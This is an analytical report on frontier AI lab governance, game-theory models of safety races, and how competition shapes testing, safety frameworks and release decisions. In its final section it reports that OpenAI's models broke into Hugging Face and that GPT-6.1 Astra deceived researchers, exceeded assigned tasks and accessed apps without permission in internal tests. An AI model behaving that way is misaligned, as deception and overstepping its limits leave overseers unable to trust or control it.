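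The founders can also overrule the Trust if enough employees vote with them, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic designed something like this from the start. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the arrangement as an experiment that large majorities of shareholders can change without the trustees' consent. The founders' 50.1% is evidently not enough to reach that majority alone. Mowshowitz expects them to run the company indefinitely, with the Trust taking over once enough of them have left.

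Anthropic calls the Trust a check on how it develops and deploys AI, but the Trust's main power is indirect. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous to sell, they could replace directors, and the new board could order a delay or dismiss the chief executive. That might work against a reckless policy but would take too long to stop a single launch. OpenAI's safety committee has more direct power to stop one.

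Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, fits that description. Christiano, one of the first trustees, now sits on OpenAI's safety committee.

### Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Google DeepMind has no independent board that could overrule its parent. Pichai can replace Kavukcuoglu or stop a Gemini release, and Alphabet's board can replace Pichai. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, have a little over half of Alphabet's votes, so together they can choose its board. Hassabis, a Nobel laureate, has a great deal of influence but no known special voting power.

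Page and Brin keep control through shares with ten votes each, and Zuckerberg does the same at Meta. Suppose a founder owns 13% of a company in ten-vote shares, while everyone else owns the other 87% in one-vote shares. The founder's part of the vote is

(13 × 10) / (13 × 10 + 87 × 1) = 130/217 ≈ 60%

Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta's shares but controls about 61% of the votes. Meta's board could vote to dismiss him, but he could then vote in a new board. Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, keeps that job only as long as Zuckerberg wants him to.

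Musk is in a similar position at SpaceX. Before the company absorbed xAI, he owned about 42% of its shares and controlled about 79% of the votes. Nobody inside Meta or SpaceX can block a release against the founder's wishes. Zuckerberg and Musk could also delay a model for a year without asking anyone, which Altman and Dario Amodei can't safely do.

### DeepSeek and Moonshot

Liang controls DeepSeek through ownership. Chinese corporate records reported in early 2025 listed him as owning about 84% of the company, mostly through other entities. No outside shareholder could have dismissed him at that time.

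Yang has more people to answer to, because Moonshot raised money from several investors. In its 2024 financial year, Alibaba spent roughly $800 million on a stake of about 36%, which later rounds will have diluted. Alibaba also competes with Moonshot, much as Google both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. Moonshot hasn't published the terms that would show whether its investors could remove Yang.

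The Chinese government has a say over releases, with no equivalent inside the American firms. Since 2023, companies that offer the public a chatbot that could influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register the chatbot. The process focuses heavily on political content, so it can block a product without making a dangerous model any safer.

### Five days in November 2023

Four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive on Friday, 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. The other two members were Altman himself and Brockman, whom they removed as chair. Brockman resigned that day.

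OpenAI's board had the legal right to fire Sam Altman in November 2023. OpenAI was then a charity controlling a for-profit company, and no investor had a vote on the charity's board. Microsoft, which had promised billions of dollars, learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Employees had been about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company fell apart. Altman was back as chief executive by Wednesday, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

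Toner later said that Altman had withheld information from the board, including his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund, and had given it inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the events found that trust between Altman and the board had broken down, that the board had not removed him over concerns about product safety, and that his conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't compare the evidence for the two accounts.

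The directors barely explained Altman's dismissal, even to staff, and they might have kept more support if they had published a detailed case. The episode therefore doesn't quite prove that safety governance can't survive financial pressure, though people often cite it as proof. But the main problem would have remained even if the board had explained itself. A software company's value lies largely in people who can leave, and in 2023 a rich partner with plenty of chips was willing to take all of them, so the board couldn't keep OpenAI together without Altman.

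Under OpenAI's new structure, staff could still pressure the board by threatening to leave, because they still own shares and rivals would still hire them. Anthropic's rules might allow founders and employees to reverse a decision by the Trust with a vote, without having to threaten to leave.

### Musk against OpenAI

Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, tried to overrule it by suing in federal court in August 2024. He alleged that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charitable trust and enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped them. He asked the court to undo the restructuring and remove both men, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and he wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to give up as much as $180 billion.

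The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, and a central question was whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, so he needed a breach that he could not reasonably have discovered before August 2021. According to the Daily Journal, Musk argued that the breach was complete, or became clear to him, only in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion and OpenAI dropped its cap on investors' profits. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit company in 2019. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had twice refused to decide the question before trial because it depended on disputed facts.

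After three weeks of testimony, nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and decided unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, 18 May, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She said there was substantial evidence for the finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot. Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and promised to appeal, according to PBS.

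The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Fortune, 2026). It also never reached the company's argument that Musk had behaved improperly by trying to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. OpenAI's lead lawyer called the suit an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Musk had an obvious commercial interest in breaking up OpenAI, but that doesn't make his complaint false.

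The outcome leaves the two attorneys general best placed to enforce OpenAI's charitable duties. They had already agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for the concessions on safety and control. The trial did give the public one useful thing, Kolter's testimony about the two delays.

### Founders or the market

OpenAI and Anthropic have become more alike since 2021, although they should have grown further apart if founders' backgrounds determined how companies behave. Both are public benefit corporations that rent enormous amounts of computing from some of the same suppliers and sell similar coding tools. Both filed in 2026 to sell shares to the public, although OpenAI then put off its sale.

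Investors also pushed OpenAI towards its new structure. SoftBank made part of its $40 billion investment in 2025 conditional on a restructuring of this kind, according to *The OpenAI Governance Transition*. Before the restructuring, the charitable mission took priority over profit in all of the company's decisions, but now it does so only in decisions about safety and security.

The comparison is imperfect because the two firms' leaders had worked together for years and shared many ideas, including the belief that larger models would keep getting better. They might have made similar choices without any pressure from the market. Zuckerberg and Musk are a better test because shareholders can't dismiss either of them. If fear of investors were the main reason firms hurry, Meta and SpaceXAI should have been the most patient developers, but both spent heavily to catch up. Even with voting control,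 Zuckerberg and Musk can lose customers and researchers to a firm with a better model.

Public positions have converged too. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed slower development within nine hours of each other (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls to slow down. The four have very different histories but faced the same worried public and the same Congress. Chinese developers, who work in a different political setting, made no similar move.

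Founders still influence how much a company restricts itself. Anthropic designed its Trust when it had little revenue and no public shareholders asking for one, so its market position doesn't easily explain that choice. Liang could pay for DeepSeek's early research from his fund, which gave him more freedom to release models for free. But market pressure also affects who leads. Google changed who ran DeepMind after delays and departures, and Brockman's new job at OpenAI is partly to help the company catch up with Anthropic.

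Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 after 27 years to co-found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that aims to automate research. He told the New York Times that working outside a public company let his team make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest. Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply the computing power.

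## Game-theory models of a race that rewards cutting safety

Even a founder with full control of a company can lose to a rival that spends less time on safety. Researchers have tried to measure this pressure by modeling AI development as a game, in which each player's best choice depends on what the others do. Their main worry is a race to the bottom, where rivals cut safety because each fears losing to one that cuts more. How far they cut in these models depends on assumptions that often don't fit the AI industry.

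### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins and switches on its AI. The AI works with probability s; otherwise, it causes a disaster that hurts everyone.

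A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. Skipping all of them adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 10, that extra point rarely makes up for a lack of skill, but if μ is 0.1, the team that takes the fewest precautions nearly always wins.

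Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, because even a team that knows its budget and staff may not know how hard the problem is. Every team then faces the same decision. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. If all teams choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n.

Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. (This doesn't depend on n. With more rivals a given team is less likely to be near the front, but the race at the front is closer, and the two effects cancel.) Taking a win from a rival is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the team gains ε × se/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous by ε, so it loses ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss:

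se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(ne)

Safety can't exceed 1, so Armstrong and colleagues give the formula as s = min(1, μ/(ne)). The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and face a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams choose s = 0.2 and face an 80% chance. Adding teams raises the risk because the gain from cutting safety stays the same, but the added danger matters to a team only if it wins, and each team is now less likely to win.

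The two-team case also shows why teams don't stay at complete safety. If both choose it, each wins half the time and has an expected value of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected value to 0.9 × 0.595 = 0.54. The other team then has a reason to cut safety too. They stop cutting at s = 0.5, where each has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, half what it would have had if both had stayed at complete safety.

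Halving enmity to 0.5 removes the danger for two teams, because the safety level s rises to 1/(2 × 0.5) = 1. For five teams, it only lowers the chance of disaster from 80% to 60%.

Enmity between companies depends partly on their financial ties. Google owns part of Anthropic and would share in its success, so Google's enmity (e) toward Anthropic should be lower than OpenAI's. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to firms that promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. A firm that would get some of the prize even if it lost has less reason to take risks to win.

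### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows results from their formulas with μ = 1.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
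| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak also knows that cutting safety is its best chance of winning. With two teams and e = 1, a team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of half that capability, so a team with c = 0.8 chooses 0.4 and a team with c = 0.2 chooses 0.1.

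When all capabilities are public, disaster is most likely when the race is close. The leader sets its safety level at its lead divided by e, because a higher level would tempt the runner-up to cut safety and overtake it. If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and e = 1, its safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%.

The abstract of *Racing to the Precipice* slightly overstates the result by saying that danger increases the more teams know about each other. The paper later acknowledges that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge at e = 0.5.

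The comparison also depends on luck. In the original model the highest score always wins, but Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the weaker side win sometimes. They call the importance of a small lead "decisiveness" and write it as m. A side with a lead of d wins with probability

1/(1 + e^(−md))

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m = 1, 65% if m = 6 and over 99% if m = 50.

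Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information unless decisiveness is high, meaning that a small lead is enough to win. In one of their examples, private information becomes safer at a decisiveness of m = 6. With public information, rivals may learn that they are far apart, in which case they compete less. They may also learn that they are almost level, which is dangerous mainly when decisiveness is high.

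Two examples from competition between states illustrate this mechanism, but they are too few to test it. The United States sped up its satellite programme after the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in 1957, whereas South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a similar race.

Information about frontier AI capabilities is partly public and partly private. Rankings show that the leading models are close, but companies can keep stronger ones to themselves. Luck also seems to matter, since Anthropic took first place after starting with less compute than two of its rivals.

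### Whether more rivals make the race more dangerous

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of rivals. In this model, every player ends up with a product and any product can cause the disaster, so the danger depends on the most reckless player. Looser restrictions make a product stronger, and a stronger product is more likely to win or takes a larger share of the market.

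Suppose every player thinks a disaster is ten times as bad as winning is good, and a product 10% stronger than its only rival has a 57% chance of winning. Polborn's formula then gives a 6.7% chance of disaster with two players and 4.5% with five. If the same 10% advantage wins 95% of the time, the chance of disaster is 42% with two players and 32% with five. These figures are for the safest equilibria. Complete recklessness is also always an equilibrium, because a player who holds back alone falls behind without making anyone safer.

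The two models give different results because they make different assumptions about when recklessness does harm. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team's carelessness does harm only if that team wins, so each team worries less about it as the number of teams grows. In Polborn's model, a reckless player can destroy everyone even if it comes last, so adding players doesn't reduce the expected harm from its recklessness. It does reduce the expected gain, because a slightly stronger product is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

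*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a later paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. As the industry splits into more firms, a larger share of its resources goes to speed, which makes the race more dangerous. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in an interview with UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm that stays out would suffer in a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win.

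It isn't obvious which model fits frontier AI better. Many developers sell products at the same time, and any of those products might cause harm, as Polborn assumes. But developers also compete for a limited supply of chips and researchers, as in the later paper. These models alone don't justify merging developers or breaking them up.

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that all teams agree on how likely and how bad a disaster would be, but real developers don't. Polborn lets players differ in how much risk they would accept to win, and finds that the player willing to accept the most risk sets the level for everyone. The others match that level because they can't reduce the danger by holding back.

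Honest mistakes have a similar effect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even developers who try to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe, and that the least cautious one may decide the outcome. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases such a system is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Shared tests would lower that figure if they made each mistake less likely, but they could also lead all the developers to make the same mistake.

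### When safety research backfires

Making a technology safer can make a race more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a technology over time. Each can wait, use a weaker version it understands well, or use the strongest version it can build.

Suppose the strongest version of a technology has a 25% chance of causing a disaster, a weaker version has a 5% chance, and both sides choose the weaker one. Researchers then reduce the strongest version's risk to 15%. If that is low enough for both sides to switch, the risk each time one of them uses the technology rises from 5% to 15%. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. Lowering the strongest version's risk to 3% would make everyone safer, as would any reduction if both sides were already using that version.

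OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows something similar, because better safeguards let the company release a model it would otherwise have to hold back. This can be reasonable, since customers also benefit from the model, but only if the safeguards work about as well as the company believes.

Stafford and colleagues also argue that a close race isn't always the most dangerous kind. If enmity is high, a state that is behind but still has a real chance may gamble on technology it barely understands. It could compete with a safer version if it caught up, and it usually wouldn't gamble if it were hopelessly behind. Helping a trailing competitor could therefore make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how far behind it is.

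### A race with no finish

Many of these models end when somebody wins, but no AI developer has won a final victory so far. The argument doesn't depend on the winner taking everything, since Polborn's results also hold if the players divide a market. The assumption that the race ends matters more, because a firm that will face the same rivals next year has to consider how they will respond.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race with no finish line. Two firms choose how fast to advance at every moment, while knowledge of how to make AI safe grows at a fixed, slower speed. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

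If the risk is low, the only equilibrium is for both firms to race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and firms hold back to stay near what they know to be safe. In between, either can happen. With g as the speed of safety progress relative to the firms' top speed, two equally advanced firms do at least as well by holding back as by racing if

yearly disaster risk ≥ (1 − g) × yearly profit growth when both race

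Suppose racing raises each firm's profits by 20% a year and safety knowledge advances half as fast as the firms can. Two firms that care only about profit would then both prefer racing to holding back if the risk of disaster were below a threshold of 0.5 × 20% = 10% a year. The threshold is so high because the firms in this model lose only their future profits in a disaster. People who also care about their own lives, or anyone else's, would stop racing at a much lower risk.

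In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress makes restraint harder because a firm is more tempted to speed up secretly if it can build a lead before its rival notices. Ignorance was the safest condition in *Racing to the Precipice*, but teams there chose their safety level once and could not respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh's result therefore seems more relevant to companies that release a new AI model every few months. Whether such companies could keep to an agreement depends on details their model leaves out, such as who checks compliance.

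The race might still have a finish if AI-assisted research makes one firm's lead permanent, and the older models would then fit better. Companies that believe this will happen have a reason to act as if there were a finish, whether or not they are right.

A real developer without rivals would still have reasons to hurry, because it would owe rent on its chips and have investors waiting for a return. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* omits these pressures, and a single team in it would choose complete safety because it would win anyway and gain nothing by finishing sooner. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into impatience, danger that falls on others, and the contest itself.

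### People playing the game

Real people don't always behave like players in a model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and earned more points. Each game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The company further ahead at the end won 100 points. A winner who had always chosen unsafe development had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the version of the game. That chance was halved for a winner who had chosen it half the time.

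The researchers' preregistered main predictions failed. Players chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and people who disliked risk in a separate test were not noticeably more careful. The best predictor of a player's choice was the opponent's previous move. When a player was level with the opponent and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe reply.

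The effect in the paper's title is less certain. When both players had just played safe, players who were behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development. The effect was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis but not in the other, and it was reversed for players who had just played unsafe against a safe opponent. Fernández Domingos and Han say these findings came from exploring the data after their original predictions had failed.

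The experiment supports the idea that carelessness spreads by imitation. It says little about catastrophes, because each player risked only their own winnings.

### When unsafe products cost their makers money

In *Racing to the Precipice*, safety only slows a team down before the finish. But a company that sells a coding tool to businesses will lose a customer if the tool deletes that customer's files. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) ask why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, even though they also benefit from being first. They find it most plausible that customers, courts and regulators make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them.

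Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI, describe responsible development as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each has a reason not to. Suppose a company thinks its rival will be careful with probability p. Call the company's payoff a if both are careful, b if only it is careful, c if only its rival is, and d if neither is. Being careful pays if

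p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

If a = 4, b = 0, c = 5 and d = 1, the left side is 4p and the right side is 4p + 1, so being careful has a lower expected payoff however much the company trusts its rival.

If customers leave a careless company when a careful one is available, c falls to 3, and being careful is the better choice when p is above one half. When both companies are careless, customers have no careful one to switch to, but a court can still punish both. If each careless company has to pay 2 in damages, c is 3 and d is −1, and being careful is the better choice whatever the rival does.

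Customers can punish a team for cutting safety only if they find out about it. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a careless team may be found out, in which case nobody adopts its product. Suppose a careless team works 1.5 times as fast as a careful rival and so gets 60% of the market instead of 50%. A one-in-six chance of being found out cancels that advantage, because it lowers the team's expected share to 5/6 × 60% = 50%.

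Business customers may pay for safety themselves. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes companies that build products on another firm's model and bear the cost when it fails. These companies have a reason to make the model safer with their own data, or to pay the developer to do so, even if the developer isn't liable for accidents.

Armstrong and colleagues didn't include liability, but it is easy to add. Suppose a team that causes a disaster also pays a penalty L, on the scale where winning safely is worth 1. Repeating the earlier derivation gives

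s = (L + μ(1 + L)/n) / (e + L), up to a maximum of 1

With five teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, a penalty as large as the prize (L = 1) raises safety from 0.2 to 0.7 and cuts the chance of disaster from 80% to 30%. A penalty a tenth as large cuts that chance only to 71%. Lower enmity still makes the race safer and extra teams still make it more dangerous, but safety no longer falls towards zero as teams are added. With L = 1 and e = 1, it stays above 0.5 however many teams there are.

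The race-to-the-bottom argument is least convincing for ordinary failures that customers notice and can trace to a product. It is more convincing for harm to people who aren't customers, such as the victims of a cyberattack that a model helped carry out. They can't take their business elsewhere, and they may struggle to prove which model the attacker used.

The argument is most convincing for very large disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion, Anthropic's value when it listed, takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but shareholders can lose at most the value of the company, so their expected loss is $15 billion. Liability gives them no financial reason to spend more than that on preventing the disaster.

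## How rivalry affects safety testing and release dates

A developer afraid of falling behind could test its models for less time, write safety rules with an exception that applies if competitors behave badly, or release a model it has doubts about. Release dates are the easiest evidence for outsiders to check, but a short testing period might just mean the testing was efficient. Written rules are better evidence of motive because companies often explain them, though a company may never use such an exception. Decisions to hold a model back are probably the most informative, since they cost the company money.

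### Shorter tests at OpenAI

Testers had six months with OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in 2023. By April 2025 they sometimes had less than a week with a new model, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which summarises a Financial Times investigation. The Financial Times spoke to eight people, some OpenAI staff and some outside testers. One said testers had found dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 only after two months, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025).

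OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster, which could explain a shorter timetable. But this doesn't address the sources' other complaint, repeated in *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), that the tests had become less thorough.

The following week, OpenAI published a new version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), under which automation saves time. Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests with pass marks that OpenAI sets in advance. If the results stay below those marks, an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, can decide that no more testing is needed. Slower work, such as laboratory studies or weeks of probing by human experts, happens when the group asks for it. Automated tests can repeat known questions cheaply, but they are less likely to find a danger that nobody thought to test for. Testers presumably found such a danger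 two months into the work on GPT-4.

OpenAI said it needed faster tests because it was releasing models more often, which it attributed to new reasoning methods that improved models with less training. That explanation is technical rather than competitive, but a company without rivals could have saved up several improvements for one release and tested them together.

### System cards that came late or not at all

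Around the same time, three developers released important models without a system card. (Google and xAI call theirs model cards.)

| Model | Release | System card | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | The first release was experimental, and Google had already tested the model for safety |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model |
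| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | A safety adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results |

Customers were using the models before outsiders could check what the company had tested for, though a missing document doesn't prove that the company skipped the tests. Google's and OpenAI's explanations also depend on labels the companies chose. OpenAI's framework covers "every frontier model" that the company plans to release, and in unclear cases its Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model is covered.

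Since January 2026, a California law has required frontier developers to publish a safety report by the day they release a new model. A delay like the six weeks between Grok 4's release and its safety report could therefore be illegal, which gives companies a reason to publish on time whatever their rivals do.

Release dates have moved closer together. Artificial Analysis counted four Google model releases in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026. Each may have had more than two weeks of testing, because a large company can test several models at once and closely related models can share some of the work. But a fast schedule leaves less time to learn from one model's problems before the next goes on sale.

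### Rules with an exception for rivals

OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to weaken its safeguards if another developer creates a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that weakening them would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

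The argument for loosening safeguards when a rival's model lacks them rests on marginal risk, the extra danger that one more model creates. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's unprotected model, strict controls on OpenAI's model inconvenience honest customers and stop few attacks. This argument holds only if the two models are about equally capable. Small increases in risk also add up. If five companies each loosen their safeguards because each judges that this adds only 2% to the overall risk, together they add about 10%.

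The last condition limits how far OpenAI can weaken its safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts at misuse and a rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could go down only to 51%, so the least careful company sets the lower limit for everyone else. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the exception, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. OpenAI is not known to have used the exception.

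Critics have paid less attention to another provision that has none of these conditions. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already create. A rival's careless release could therefore make OpenAI's planned safeguards seem good enough, without OpenAI having to announce anything.

Other companies had made similar reservations. In its February 2025 framework, which it replaced that September, Google DeepMind described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on what other developers did. Under its 2025 framework, Meta assessed whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic attack. This was not an explicit exception, but a rival's release of a similar model could lower the risk rating of Meta's own.

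Anthropic put one of the earliest such exceptions in a footnote to its 2024 policy. It said it might lower its safeguards if another company passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections, but that it would then acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy, dropping a promise to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. Competitors were part of the reason. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reports. In a statement to Business Insider, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

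Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because of what it expected competitors to do, which is how a race to the bottom begins in the race models.

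Competition was not the only reason Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside Anthropic, thinks it was a mistake to make such specific commitments. An earlier revision, in 2024, had little to do with rivals. Anthropic lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six because the shorter interval had pushed staff to run tests frequently instead of improving them.

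The new policy replaces the promise with commitments that depend on what competitors do. Most apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could do the work of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
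| All competitors at that level have strong safeguards | To match or exceed them, and to delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost | To make a serious effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close and a competitor has weak safeguards | Nothing specific, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

The last row probably describes the present market best, because the leading models are close and one careless competitor is enough to rule out the second row. Anthropic has warned investors that it might be about to reach that level, so these commitments could matter soon.

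OpenAI's exception allows it to do less when a competitor behaves badly. Anthropic's commitments give rivals a better incentive, because a competitor that improves its safeguards can oblige Anthropic to improve too. But the second commitment applies only when Anthropic has "strong evidence" about what happens inside other companies, which it will rarely have.

In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed the July version of its policy as current. OpenAI was still using its 2025 framework in September, when it classified Astra as a Critical cyber risk in *Path to Astra*. Later that month, it was working on new rules for frontier training, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The new rules may not keep the exception for rivals.

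### Models that companies held back

OpenAI delayed some of its model development in August 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good answers, for two weeks on the models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also began monitoring far more of its research, which added roughly 20% to the inference compute of the monitored work.

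eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters there was great urgency to prepare for models similar to the company's own "happening outside of OpenAI".

A month later OpenAI shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It had expected the model to be a big improvement, especially on long tasks without human help. In internal tests the model deceived researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

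OpenAI held the model back even though it was short of money and in a close contest with Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest story about a race to the bottom. But the delay probably cost it little. GPT-6 Astra was only a few weeks old, and GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale by mid-November, so OpenAI went without its planned upgrade for two to seven weeks. Its revenue was about $10 billion a quarter, so losing 1% of sales for seven weeks would have cost around $54 million.

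OpenAI also had a commercial reason to be careful, because a business that lets a model work unsupervised will quickly notice if the model lies or opens applications without permission. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of how OpenAI would handle dangers to people who aren't customers.

Anthropic has restricted access to its strongest models. In April 2026 it offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, mainly so they could find and fix security flaws before attackers did. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic also delayed some training.

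The pause on releases does Anthropic little commercial harm at first. Anthropic already had the top-ranked public model, Fable 5.2, which was three weeks old. The company was also short of chips, so it can use the ones it saves for research or existing customers, and its staff may still benefit from the unreleased models. The pause will do more harm if OpenAI or Google overtakes Fable 5.2 and customers start to leave. If Anthropic keeps to its pause after that, it will have given much stronger evidence that a company can put safety ahead of commercial pressure.

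### The race to the top

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also make companies safer. Anthropic calls this a race to the top, meaning that rivals copy safety practices that win staff, customers or reputation. Amodei writes that other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and that they have to match responsible practices because these attract talented people. He adds that the public can supervise the whole industry better when a company publishes detailed analyses of risk.

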